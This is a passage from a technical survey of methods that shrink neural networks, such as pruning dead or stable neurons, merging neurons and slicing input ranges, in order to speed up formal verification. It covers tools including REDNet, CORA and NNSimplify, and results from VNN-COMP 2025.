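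The size of the region mattered much more for the ReLU network. Increasing ε from 0.001 to 0.005 nearly doubled the share of neurons that had to remain. For a very small region, with ε = 0.001, Ladner and Althoff report reductions similar to the largest in DeepAbstract, but with a sound guarantee for the original network.

Deleting inputs can also save time. For a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, CORA kept 28 of the 784 input pixels on average and covered the others with intervals. This cut the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

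CORA can also reuse a reduced network on any part of the original region, because the ranges remain valid there. In one ACAS Xu example, it reduced the network once, to 61% of its neurons, and used the result for every subregion of a branch-and-bound search. Verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the reduction.

The largest network had convolutional layers with up to 32,768 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 images. Ladner and Althoff report how much CORA reduced the network, but not how long verification took.

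### Proving that the merge is sound

CORA's guarantees, like CEGAR-NN's, depend on the merging code being correct. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes pairing Marabou's certificate for the reduced network with a second proof that the reduced network's possible outputs always include the original's output.

The proposal encodes an interval bias for Marabou either as two inequalities, one for each end of the interval, or as an extra input with the same limits.

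For the second proof, a checker works through the network one layer at a time. It confirms that the reduced network keeps the right weights and that the interval biases cover the deleted neurons' contributions. In the paper's example with three deleted neurons, two always output zero, and the third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the next layer's bias has to include that interval.

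However, the paper's corresponding inequalities for Marabou use −0.05 and 0.45, which it earlier gave as the bounds on the whole output. An independent checker could catch this kind of error. It could also use exact arithmetic, which would be slower but avoid rounding errors.

The certificates could also be much shorter than usual, because Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits and a reduced network may need fewer of them. To avoid wasted work, the proposed procedure first runs the verifier without producing a proof and generates the certificate only after the verifier returns UNSAT.

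The 2025 paper describes this as work in progress and reports no experiments. It leaves the implementation and measurements of proof size, verification time and checking time to future work.

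## Can a guarantee pass between a network and its pruned version?

After ordinary pruning, a guarantee proved for one network may not hold for the other. To link the two, researchers can remove only what a proof shows can be removed, prove that the two networks agree closely enough, or reuse parts of one network's proof when verifying the other. All three methods require some verification, which is the slow step that pruning was meant to speed up.

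### Deleting neurons that always output zero

*Simplifying Neural Networks Using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2020) looks for dead neurons, which output zero for every allowed input. Deleting a dead neuron doesn't change the network's output for those inputs, so any proof about the smaller network also holds for the original, and vice versa. The smaller network needs no fine-tuning.

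Small weights don't reliably show which neurons are dead. Suppose two neurons always have the same value v, and a third computes ReLU(v − v). The third neuron is dead, but its incoming weights are 1 and −1, so magnitude pruning is no more likely to remove them than other weights of the same size.

Their tool, NNSimplify, works in three steps:

1. Run the network on random inputs and rule out every neuron that outputs a non-zero value at least once. The remaining neurons are candidates.
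2. For each candidate, ask a verifier whether any allowed input makes its output non-zero. The query leaves out all later layers, because they can't affect the answer.
3. Delete the candidates for which the verifier returns UNSAT, along with any neurons that no longer feed into anything.

Gokulanathan and colleagues used Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,500 hidden neurons in total. Testing each network on 20,000 random inputs left 1,069 candidates for removal. With a limit of four hours per query, Marabou marked 535 of them as removable, found 15 that could be non-zero and timed out on 519. The tool keeps a neuron when its query times out, so it removed 4% of the neurons overall. The most it removed from a single network was 29 of 300 neurons, or about 10%.

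The guarantee is slightly weaker than exact equivalence. Marabou can't express the condition "v is not zero", where v is the neuron's output, so the queries checked whether v could reach 0.01. An UNSAT answer shows only that v stays below 0.01. On one network, thresholds from 0.00001 to 0.1 gave almost the same set of removable neurons, so most of them are probably dead. An exact test would check whether the neuron's weighted sum can reach zero, because if it can't, the ReLU always outputs zero.

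### Finding every stable neuron at once

Stable neurons include those that are always active as well as dead ones. An always-active neuron is linear, so we can also remove it by adjusting the layers around it. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) remove both types in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* and call the result exact compression. For MNIST, their guarantee covers every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, including images that look nothing like digits.

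The obvious way to test whether a neuron is stable is to solve two optimisation problems, one for the highest value of its weighted sum and one for the lowest. Serra and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that instability is much easier to prove than stability. Two inputs prove that a neuron is unstable if one makes it active and the other makes it inactive.

Their algorithm keeps two lists, one of neurons not yet found active and one of neurons not yet found inactive. It first runs the training images through the network and shortens both lists. It then gives a mixed-integer solver the single problem of finding an input that puts as many listed neurons as possible into the state not yet found for them. Whenever the solver finds such an input, the algorithm removes those neurons from the lists and the search continues. Once the solver proves that no input can put any listed neuron into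 its missing state, every neuron still on a list is stable.

Serra and colleagues found that this method was a median of 83 times faster than the previous one on MNIST and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10. They still had to stop at networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, because larger ones mostly exceeded the three-hour limit.

How much of a network could be removed depended on its training. Networks trained without an L1 penalty had almost no removable neurons. On sufficiently large MNIST networks, a penalty that left accuracy unchanged made about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections removable. In 14 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, some level of penalty both improved accuracy and made exact compression possible. However, a stronger penalty made the search considerably slower.

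Magnitude pruning would have missed many of the connections that exact compression removed. Some were so large that magnitude pruning would have kept them until it had removed 99% of the network.

Serra and colleagues also tried using only the training images to decide which neurons were stable. On MNIST, this method marked about 32% of neurons as stable, and only about 1.2% of those turned out to be unstable on the test images. It preserves the network's behaviour on ordinary images very well but, like DeepAbstract's sampled radius, it can't support a robustness proof.

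### Merging neurons that are multiples of each other

Some unstable neurons are also removable without any error. Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, borrow a condition called lumpability from the study of Markov chains, where it identifies states that can be combined without changing the results. In a neural network, it identifies neurons whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other. For example, let

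a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), b = ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂ + 3), y = 2a + 4b.

For any positive r, ReLU(rz) = r·ReLU(z), so b = 3a for every input. We can delete b and write y = 2a + 12a = 14a, and we can check this by comparing weights alone. Prabhakar's exact bisimulation covers the case where the multiple is 1.

The condition can wrongly treat neurons as equal when several layers change together. As published, it compares the total original weight that each neuron receives from a group in the previous layer. Suppose p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(3x) form a group, and the next layer contains c = ReLU(p + 3q) and d = ReLU(3p + q). Both c and d receive a total weight of 4, so the condition treats them as equal. But q = 3p, so c = 10p and d = 6p. We can avoid this error by merging p and q first and then comparing the updated weights, 10 and 6.

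Exact multiples are unlikely in an ordinary trained network, so Ressi and colleagues also studied looser conditions. One condition allows a neuron's weights to be a combination of several other neurons' weights. The replacement is then exact only when the weighted sums being combined don't have opposite signs. For example, with weighted sums of 2 and −1, ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. Another condition allows small differences in the weights, which cause errors that pass on to later layers.

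These conditions were tested on layers made redundant on purpose. In a typical test, 32 neurons in a layer of 128 were kept, the other 96 were overwritten with combinations of those 32, and the rest of the network was retrained. When all the weights were positive, all 96 could be deleted without changing the output. This is a very favourable case because, as the paper notes, such a layer behaves linearly, with its neurons effectively always active. Small differences in the weights did limited damage, especially when each deleted neuron depended on many others. When the weights had mixed signs, accuracy fell quickly. The experiments don't measure how many neurons an ordinary trained network could lose.

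### Slicing the input range

A neuron that is unstable over all inputs may be stable over a small part of them. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) use this to remove far more neurons from ACAS Xu. They divide the range of each of the five inputs into eight equal parts, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 regions, and simplify a separate copy of the network for each region. At run time, a system looks up the region that contains the current input and runs that region's small network.

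For each region, the method first uses a mixed-integer solver to bound every neuron, with a limit of ten seconds per bound. It then runs 100,000 random inputs to rule out neurons that take both states. Finally, it runs Marabou for up to four hours on each remaining query.

In a random sample of 50 regions, the solver's bounds showed that 68.5% of neurons were stable on average, and the random inputs showed that another 26.4% were not. Marabou checked the remaining 5.1% and proved a further 1.7% of all neurons stable, which brought the total to 70.2%, compared with 4.2% over the whole input range. In some regions, Lahav and Katz could remove every hidden neuron, so the network became a single linear function, while in another they could remove only 58%.

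Slicing works for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. Splitting the range of each pixel in an MNIST image into just two parts would give 2⁷⁸⁴ regions.

### Reducing the network for one query

A robustness query already limits the inputs to a small region, so the whole input range does not need to be sliced. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, build a reduced network, called REDNet, for each query. Their tool uses CROWN to find stable neurons, then deletes the inactive ones and merges the active ones.

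Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden neurons and two outputs. CROWN shows that one hidden neuron is always inactive and three are always active. Only one neuron, u, is unstable. Replacing the active neurons with their linear formulas gives

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − u, y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + u.

The inputs now connect directly to the outputs, which many verifiers don't support. The tool therefore restores the usual layers by adding one always-active neuron for each output:

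m₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2), m₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 7).

The outputs become y₁ = m₁ − 1 − u and y₂ = m₂ + u. The extra 1 in m₁ keeps its weighted sum from going below zero, and y₁ subtracts that 1. The hidden layer now has three neurons instead of five.

In general, this step replaces all the active neurons in a layer with as many neurons as the next layer has, so it works best when the next layer is small. The tool starts at the last hidden layer, which usually feeds only a few outputs, and works backwards so that each reduced layer helps to shrink the one before it.

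Within the query's region, REDNet's reduced network gives the same outputs as the original, apart from rounding, so both proofs and counterexamples carry over to the original. With Ladner and Althoff's CORA or NARv's Freeze step, counterexamples from the reduced network can be spurious. Outside the region, a neuron that REDNet deleted might become active, so the guarantee no longer applies and a different image needs a new reduction.

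Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on 12 networks with about 30 robustness queries each, leaving out queries with known counterexamples. The table shows four of the networks. The last column gives α,β-CROWN's average time on queries that it finished both with and without the reduction:

| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Time to reduce | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 992 | 0.14 s | 100.5 → 89.8 s |
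| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 0.32 s | 43.3 → 26.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 0.64 s | 39.3 → 30.8 s |
| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 3.50 s | 14.3 → 5.7 s |

The largest network lost over 97% of its ReLUs, but verification became only 2.5 times faster. The reduction removes only stable neurons, so α,β-CROWN still has to split the same unstable ones. The reduction also replaces convolutions with fully connected layers, which can take longer to compute. Across all 12 networks, verification was on average 1.5 times faster, and α,β-CROWN proved 346 properties instead of 335.

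PRIMA, which runs on ordinary processors, gained more. It proved 98 properties instead of 61, and 21 of the extra 37 came from two CIFAR-100 networks on which it had always timed out before. The complete verifier VeriNet proved 102 instead of 81, but 18 of the extra 21 came from two networks that it couldn't load in their original form. Most of its extra proofs therefore came from the simpler format, although VeriNet also ran 1.65 times faster on average.

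### Proving that two networks agree

If pruning removes neurons that aren't stable, we have to compare the pruned network with the original. Lahav and Katz do this with a query that contains both networks and gives them the same input. A verifier then checks whether their outputs can differ. If the result is UNSAT, their outputs match across the whole input region. The layers before the first change are identical, so the query needs only one copy of them.

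A neuron's effect can cancel out later in the network. Suppose an unstable neuron h feeds two neurons that both compute ReLU(h + 1), and the output subtracts one from the other. Replacing h with zero changes the values of both neurons but not the output.

For a classifier, the query can be limited to whether the two networks ever choose different classes. In one of Lahav and Katz's examples, removing a neuron changes the scores for an input from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6. The first class still wins, and the same is true for every other input in the region. A proof of local robustness then transfers from either network to the other, because it concerns only the winning class, but a proof that a score stays below some limit doesn't transfer.

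Removing several neurons together can change the winning class even if removing any one of them would not. Lahav and Katz therefore first use Marabou to find neurons that can each be removed alone. They add these to a set one at a time, keeping each only if random inputs reveal no disagreement between the original and pruned networks, and then verify the whole set with one query. This query succeeded in 75% of the regions they checked. On average, these comparisons raised the share of neurons removed from 70.2% to 82.5%. Another 7.2% of neurons remained undecided because Marabou timed out.

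A guarantee can also transfer when the networks' outputs differ by a limited amount. If no output differs by more than d, a proof that the pruned network's output is at most c shows that the original's is at most c + d. As with merged neurons, a robustness proof transfers if the winning class in the pruned network always leads by more than 2d, because each of the two scores compared can be off by d.

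Lahav and Katz obtain such a limit by replacing unstable ReLUs with straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line with the smallest maximum error is

u/(u − l)·z − lu/(2(u − l)).

The maximum error equals the line's second term, −lu/(2(u − l)). If z ranges from −0.2 to 1, the line is 0.833z + 0.083, so the error is at most 0.083. Replacing the ReLU with z could cause an error of up to 0.2, and replacing it with zero could cause an error of up to 1.

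They then carry these errors forward through the weights, but the resulting limit on the output error grows quickly. Over the whole ACAS Xu input range, allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron let them remove 4.6% of neurons, with an output limit of 2.64. Allowing 0.01 let them remove only 4.9%, and the limit rose to 525.1. A robustness proof would then need a lead of over 1,050.

Lahav and Katz acknowledge that their limits are far from tight. This is partly because their formula counts each replacement's error twice, once as the maximum error and again through the line's constant term. The double counting is safe but makes the limit larger than necessary.

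Another approach is to track the difference between the networks directly. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.9x) differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. Bounding the two outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.9, which only guarantee that the outputs differ by at most 1.

For a whole layer, let W and W′ be the weights before and after pruning, and let v and v′ be the values coming from the previous layer. If the biases are unchanged, the weighted sums differ by

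W′v′ − Wv = W′(v′ − v) + (W′ − W)v.

The first term carries forward the earlier difference, and the second contains only the weights that pruning changed. We can repeat this calculation layer by layer. The limit can be small when pruning removes only weak connections. Fine-tuning after pruning changes the other weights too, so the second term covers the whole layer.

*ReluDiff* (2020) presents a tool for this problem, which is called differential verification. The evaluation compares the tool with ReluVal and DeepPoly, which are designed to verify single networks, so they must analyse the two networks combined into one.

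### Reusing a proof of the original

Even if a network and its pruned version don't agree closely, a proof about the original can reduce the work of verifying the pruned one. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic call this proof transfer. The parts of the proof we can reuse depend on which layers pruning has changed.

Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and let the first hidden layer be

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

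Suppose the verifier has proved that the later layers satisfy the property whenever h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1.2. Deleting the weight 0.1 changes the range of h₁ from [0, 1.1] to [0, 1], still within those limits. If pruning has not changed the later layers, the proof for them still holds, and the verifier only has to recompute the first layer's bounds.

If pruning has also changed the later layers, that part of the proof no longer applies. The verifier can still try the same limits of 0 to 1.2, but it has to prove again that they are enough. If it succeeds, the new proof applies to every query on the pruned network that has the same output condition and keeps h₁ and h₂ within those limits.

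A verifier can also reuse the cases into which it divided the original query. Every neuron is either active or inactive, so the same cases still cover all inputs after pruning. The bounds for each case depend on the weights, so the verifier has to recompute them. If the original search ended with 50 cases, it computed bounds 99 times, once for each final case and once for each of the 49 earlier cases it split. Starting from the final 50 would save about half of those calculations if the same cases are enough for the pruned network. But if pruning has made the query much easier, a new search might need only a few cases, and starting with 50 would be slower.

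When checking the pruned network, the verifier can't assume that the cases it ruled out for the original are still impossible. Unlike the merging used in residual reasoning, pruning can either raise or lower the output, so a case with no violations in the original network may contain one in the pruned network.

### When is the cost repaid?

On average, REDNet saves more time on a single query than it spends reducing the network, and this held for all 12 networks. On the largest, the reduction takes 3.5 seconds and saves 8.6 seconds of verification. The reduction is fast because REDNet finds stable neurons with bounds that are quick to compute, and keeps any neuron that those bounds don't prove stable.

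Removing dead neurons with Marabou takes far longer. The 519 timeouts alone took 2,076 hours, or about 46 hours per network. In the 2019 merging experiments, Marabou took a median of almost 18 hours per ACAS Xu property query. If removing 4% of the neurons also saved 4% of that time, it would take about 65 queries to recover the time spent on the reduction. The saving may be smaller, because dead neurons don't add any cases to the search. Gokulanathan and colleagues mainly wanted to make the networks small enough for aircraft with limited memory, where the benefit lasts as long as the network is in use.

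The same is true of slicing. Bounding 300 neurons from above and below, with up to ten seconds for each bound, could take 100 minutes per region. All 32,768 regions could take about six years of computing, although they can run in parallel. Slicing could make sense for a system that needs very fast answers and has room to store thousands of small networks. For a single verification query, dividing the input range only where a proof requires it takes less computation.

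Proving that a network and its pruned version agree is worthwhile only if the result can be used for more than one query. The query that compares them contains both networks and can have almost twice as many neurons as the original, so a verifier that can solve it may also be able to verify the original directly. An agreement proof over a large region can be reused, because every later proof about the pruned network within that region carries over to the original.

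The slicing results suggest using the quick methods first. Bounds with a ten-second limit identified 83% of the neurons that Lahav and Katz removed, and queries with a four-hour limit identified the rest.

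## Which combinations have been tested, and on how large a network?

Researchers have tested pruning on much larger networks than they have used for most forms of merging. The table lists the main combinations of reduction method and verifier. Counts refer to hidden neurons unless otherwise noted, and a blank cell means the source reports no test.

| Reduction | Verifier | Dataset | Neurons before → after | Proof covers the original? | Source |
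|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network slimming | Marabou, MIPVerify, ERAN | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 112 → 27 | No | *Verification of Neural Networks* |
| Weight pruning | Marabou, MIPVerify, ERAN | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 112 (removes weights) | No | *Verification of Neural Networks* |
| Network slimming | β-CROWN | Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | about 76,000 → 35% of channels | No | Li, Chen and colleagues |
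| Weight pruning | β-CROWN | Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | about 76,000 (removes weights) | No | Li, Chen and colleagues |
| Weight pruning | α,β-CROWN | MNIST, Mars frost | removes weights | No | Le and Cao, *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* |
| Neuron pruning | Gurobi | MNIST | 400 → about 200 | No | Cacciola and colleagues |
| Weight and ReLU pruning | MIPVerify | MNIST | 4,804, of which 1,518 → 278 unstable | No | Xiao and colleagues |
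| Removing stable neurons (REDNet) | α,β-CROWN, PRIMA, VeriNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | up to 286,820 → 7,207 | Yes | Zhong and colleagues |
| Merging by sign (CEGAR-NN) | Marabou | ACAS Xu | 310 → 104 or 385, with inputs and outputs | Yes | Elboher and colleagues |
| Merging and freezing (NARv) | Marabou, Planet | ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 300 → 210–271 on ACAS Xu | Yes | Liu, Xing and colleagues |
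| Cutting connections (CNN-Abs) | Marabou | MNIST | 2,719–4,636 → varies by query | Yes | Ostrovsky and colleagues |
| Clustering (DeepAbstract) | DeepPoly | MNIST | 1,800 → 1,560 | Not reliably | Ashok and colleagues |
| Linear combinations (LiNNA) | | MNIST | up to 80% removed | | Chau and colleagues |
| Merging by bounds | CORA | ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 1,200 → about 350 on MNIST | Yes | Ladner and Althoff |
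| Merging by bounds | Marabou, with certificates | | | Yes, by design | *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* |

For REDNet, NARv and merging by bounds, "yes" applies only within the input region for which the tool computed its bounds.

Among methods whose proofs also hold for the original network, REDNet was tested on the largest network, but it removes only neurons that are already linear for the query. With Marabou or Planet as the verifier, sound merging was tested on networks with up to 600 hidden neurons, and CNN-Abs on networks with up to 4,636. CORA reduced layers of up to 32,768 neurons, but no verification times were reported.

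### Pruning and abstraction in one tool

No experiment in the table prunes a network and then merges its neurons. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020) set out to combine pruning and abstraction refinement in a single tool, NeVer 2.0. Its predecessor, NeVer, could train small networks, verify them by abstraction refinement, and retrain them to remove a fault if it found a counterexample.

The NeVer 2.0 prototype trains fully connected ReLU networks, applies slimming or weight pruning, and passes the result to Marabou, ERAN or MIPVerify. It didn't include its developers' own abstraction-refinement algorithms, which were still in development. The prototype's published results repeat those of *Verification of Neural Networks*, so they aren't independent evidence.

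Those results do help to separate the effect of sparsity training from the effect of removing neurons. The table shows how many MNIST queries each verifier solved on the larger network, which has 224 hidden neurons, in the setting with the strongest pruning:

| Verifier | Queries | Ordinary training | Sparsity training, nothing removed | After slimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 19 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
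| MIPVerify | 20 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| ERAN | 20 | 0 | 20 | 19 |

For MIPVerify and ERAN, removing neurons added nothing to the gain from the penalty on the scale factors. Marabou solved no queries until slimming had removed neurons. The numerical errors mentioned earlier may explain some of its failures.

The ERAN results already combine slimming with abstract interpretation, because ERAN encloses the neurons' values before it uses exact methods. Another way to enclose values is with a star set, which describes each point as a fixed centre plus a combination of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the coefficients. According to *NNV* (2020), star sets are easier than general polyhedra to multiply by a layer's weights and to cut with a linear inequality.

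In the earlier two-neuron example with x in [−1, 2], the set starts as x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 2, and the two weighted sums are α and −α. The exact method splits the set at α = 0. In one part the neurons output α and 0, with α between 0 and 2. In the other they output 0 and −α, with α between −1 and 0. The network's output, y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), is at most 2 in both parts. An approximate version keeps one larger set instead of splitting.

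In the exact method, each unstable neuron can double the number of sets, so slimming should help for the same reason it helps other complete verifiers. But none of the three verifiers in the NeVer 2.0 prototype uses star sets, so the prototype's results don't show how large that benefit would be.

### What would pruning first and merging second prove?

Suppose a developer slims a network, deploys the slimmed version and merges its neurons only for verification. A proof about the merged network then covers the deployed network, but not the one that existed before slimming. Take the earlier merging example, with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], and add a neuron d that responds only weakly:

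a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), b = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), d = ReLU(0.1x₂), y = a + 2b + d.

Slimming would delete d. Merging a and b then gives 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), which never exceeds 6, so the slimmed network's output never exceeds 6 either. To cover the original network as well, we can freeze d at its upper limit of 0.1 instead of deleting it, which raises the proved limit to 6.1.

Sparsity training could therefore be useful even without ordinary pruning. It leaves many neurons with narrow ranges, which make NARv's Freeze step and CORA's merging more accurate. Freezing also removes neurons, which seemed necessary for Marabou in the 2020 experiment. But the errors add up, so freezing 100 neurons that can each be off by 0.1, with outgoing weights of 1, could raise the bound by 10.

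Merging may also have little left to remove after slimming. DeepAbstract removed 62% of the neurons from its widest MNIST networks but only 6% from its narrowest, and slimming makes a network narrower. Merging by sign has to split neurons before it can merge them, so the 27 neurons left in the slimmed 2020 network could first become 54. Researchers could test whether the two methods work well together by running the same queries on the original network, a pruned version, a merged version, and a version that is both pruned and merged.

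### How large are the networks in VNN-COMP 2025?

VNN-COMP 2025 gives a more recent picture of what verifiers can handle. Kaulen and colleagues report results for seven tools. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each a set of related queries, and an extended track held nine more that fewer teams had voted for. The time limits within a benchmark could add up to at most six hours. The table shows six of the regular benchmarks, with "inputs" counting the values that determine the network's input:

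| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| NN4Sys (database and video systems) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% |
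| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |

The largest network in either track was VGG16, a 138-million-parameter image classifier in the extended track. Its queries ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, yet three tools solved every query about them. These networks have only five inputs, and each query limits those inputs to small ranges. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting neurons into cases. The CIFAR-100 networks are much smaller, but all 3,072 of their input values can vary. The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark also removed the queries that basic CROWN could prove, so the remaining ones were harder than average.

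An overall success rate would not show these differences. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 queries in the regular track, but 1,080 of them came from safeNLP, whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons each. A query also counts as solved if the verifier finds a counterexample. On the CORA benchmark, whose networks have seven layers of 250 neurons, α,β-CROWN found 131 counterexamples and completed only 22 proofs.

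The highest score on CIFAR-100 needs particular caution. The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries (95%), but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claimed proofs conflict with a counterexample. The main scoring didn't penalise NNV for this, but a second scoring, which allowed for tiny rounding errors, gave it 19 incorrect results across the regular track. NNV's entry included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

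ACAS Xu has become a much weaker test of new methods because current verifiers leave little room for a reduction method to solve more of its queries. Three tools solved all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In the 2019 merging experiments, Marabou alone solved 35 of 90 property queries, with a limit of 20 hours for each, though the queries and hardware were different.

### Do the leading tools shrink the network?

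None of the seven teams mentions pruning or merging neurons when describing its tool. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The team behind CORA, which came fourth, describes zonotopes, splitting and a way to narrow down the unsafe inputs, but not the neuron merging that Ladner and Althoff developed. The descriptions are short, so a tool may simplify networks internally without its team mentioning it.

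Clip-and-Verify, the new feature in α,β-CROWN, reduces the search instead of the network. It discards parts of a case that can't contain a violation and uses what remains to tighten the bounds. Its developers report that this cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half in one application to control systems.

The competition rules also discourage ordinary pruning. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that verified a pruned network instead of the original would need 15 correct answers to make up for each mistake. The organisers check counterexamples by running them on the original network. A sound reduction such as REDNet's wouldn't have this problem.

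### Why do measures of size disagree?

Parameter count mainly affects how much memory a network needs and how long one pass through it takes. The difficulty of verifying the network depends more on how many ReLUs it has and how many of them are unstable. A network can have many parameters but relatively few ReLUs, or the reverse.

A layer can have many parameters and few neurons, or the reverse. In the standard VGG16 design, the first fully connected layer has about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters but only 4,096 ReLUs. The first two convolutional layers have fewer than 39,000 parameters but about 6.4 million ReLUs, because they apply the same few weights at every position in the image. Pruning weights in the fully connected layer could therefore remove most of the network's parameters and leave almost all its ReLUs.

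Parameter counts can also include zero weights, which have no effect on the output. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Their designer wrote several separate computation paths as one fully connected network, which required many zero weights. Weight pruning also sets weights to zero, so a pruned network can have the same parameter count as before unless the count excludes zeros.

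Neuron counts depend on what researchers include. *Verification of Neural Networks* counts 896 neurons in its smaller network, but 784 of these are input pixels. The other 112 are the hidden neurons listed in the first table. About 50,000 of the network's roughly 53,000 connections link the pixels to the first hidden layer.

The number of unstable neurons depends on the training and the query as well as the architecture. Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network, with 48,064 ReLUs, had about 120 unstable neurons, while Liu, Zhao and colleagues' network with the same architecture had more than 20,000 at a larger ε. The two networks have the same number of parameters and neurons, but verifying the second could require checking vastly more cases.

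ReluSplitter, a benchmark in the extended track, exploits this difference. It makes a query harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum z lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is always active and outputs z. We can replace it with two neurons, because

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both new neurons are unstable, although the change does not alter the network's output for any input. A verifier that detected the pattern could reverse the change, but one that treated the two neurons separately might have to split both.

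### Has anyone reduced a transformer for verification?

Most of the networks so far are fully connected or convolutional, but modern language models and many image models are transformers. VNN-COMP 2025 included a transformer benchmark based on CIFAR-10. Its two networks have two or three layers, three attention heads each and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% and 62% of images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team replaced a normalisation step that is hard to verify. The team also made the networks small from the start, so this benchmark doesn't test whether reducing a trained transformer helps.

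Merging by sign is hard to apply to transformers. In an ordinary layer, the weight between two neurons is fixed, so the tool can work out whether raising a neuron raises or lowers the output. Attention multiplies together two values that both depend on the input. If the output is u·v, raising u raises the output when v is 1 and lowers it when v is −1, so u fits neither class. Merging by bounds may be easier to adapt, since it needs only a valid range for each deleted neuron.

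Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, used a different method to reduce larger transformers. It divides a trained classifier into one component per class. Each component starts as a copy of the whole network, and the method learns which neurons or channels to remove while keeping the remaining weights fixed. The combined classifier chooses the class whose component gives the highest score.

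The method focuses especially on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the answer. For a given input, it finds an altered version that the network classifies differently, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the two to get closer to the boundary. To evaluate the result, Lee and colleagues take the 20% of sampled inputs on which the winning class has the smallest lead. The combined classifier may disagree with the original on at most 10% of these. Each component must also lose at least 30% of its neurons, and any two components may share at most half of the neurons that either of them uses.

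BERT-small, a small language transformer, met all three conditions on a task with 14 topics. Each component lost half its neurons, and the combined classifier disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the inputs near the boundary. On a news task with four categories, disagreement was 21.3%. The two image classifiers, a convolutional network and the transformer DeiT-small, also disagreed too often with their originals.

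Lee and colleagues claim in their introduction that decomposition makes verification more scalable, but they didn't run a verifier and leave the connection to verification for future work. The agreement they measured is also not enough to extend a robustness proof to the original network, since even one disagreement within the region could invalidate the proof.

Smaller components wouldn't necessarily make verification easier either. Fourteen components at half size have about seven times as many neurons in total as the original, so checking them together could be harder than checking the original. A verifier could check them one at a time if it used a stricter condition, for example that the correct class always scores above 2 and every other class always scores below 2. But this condition can fail even when the correct class always has the highest score. If the correct class scores 3 against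 2.5 on one input and 1.5 against 1 on another, it wins both times, but no single threshold separates the scores.
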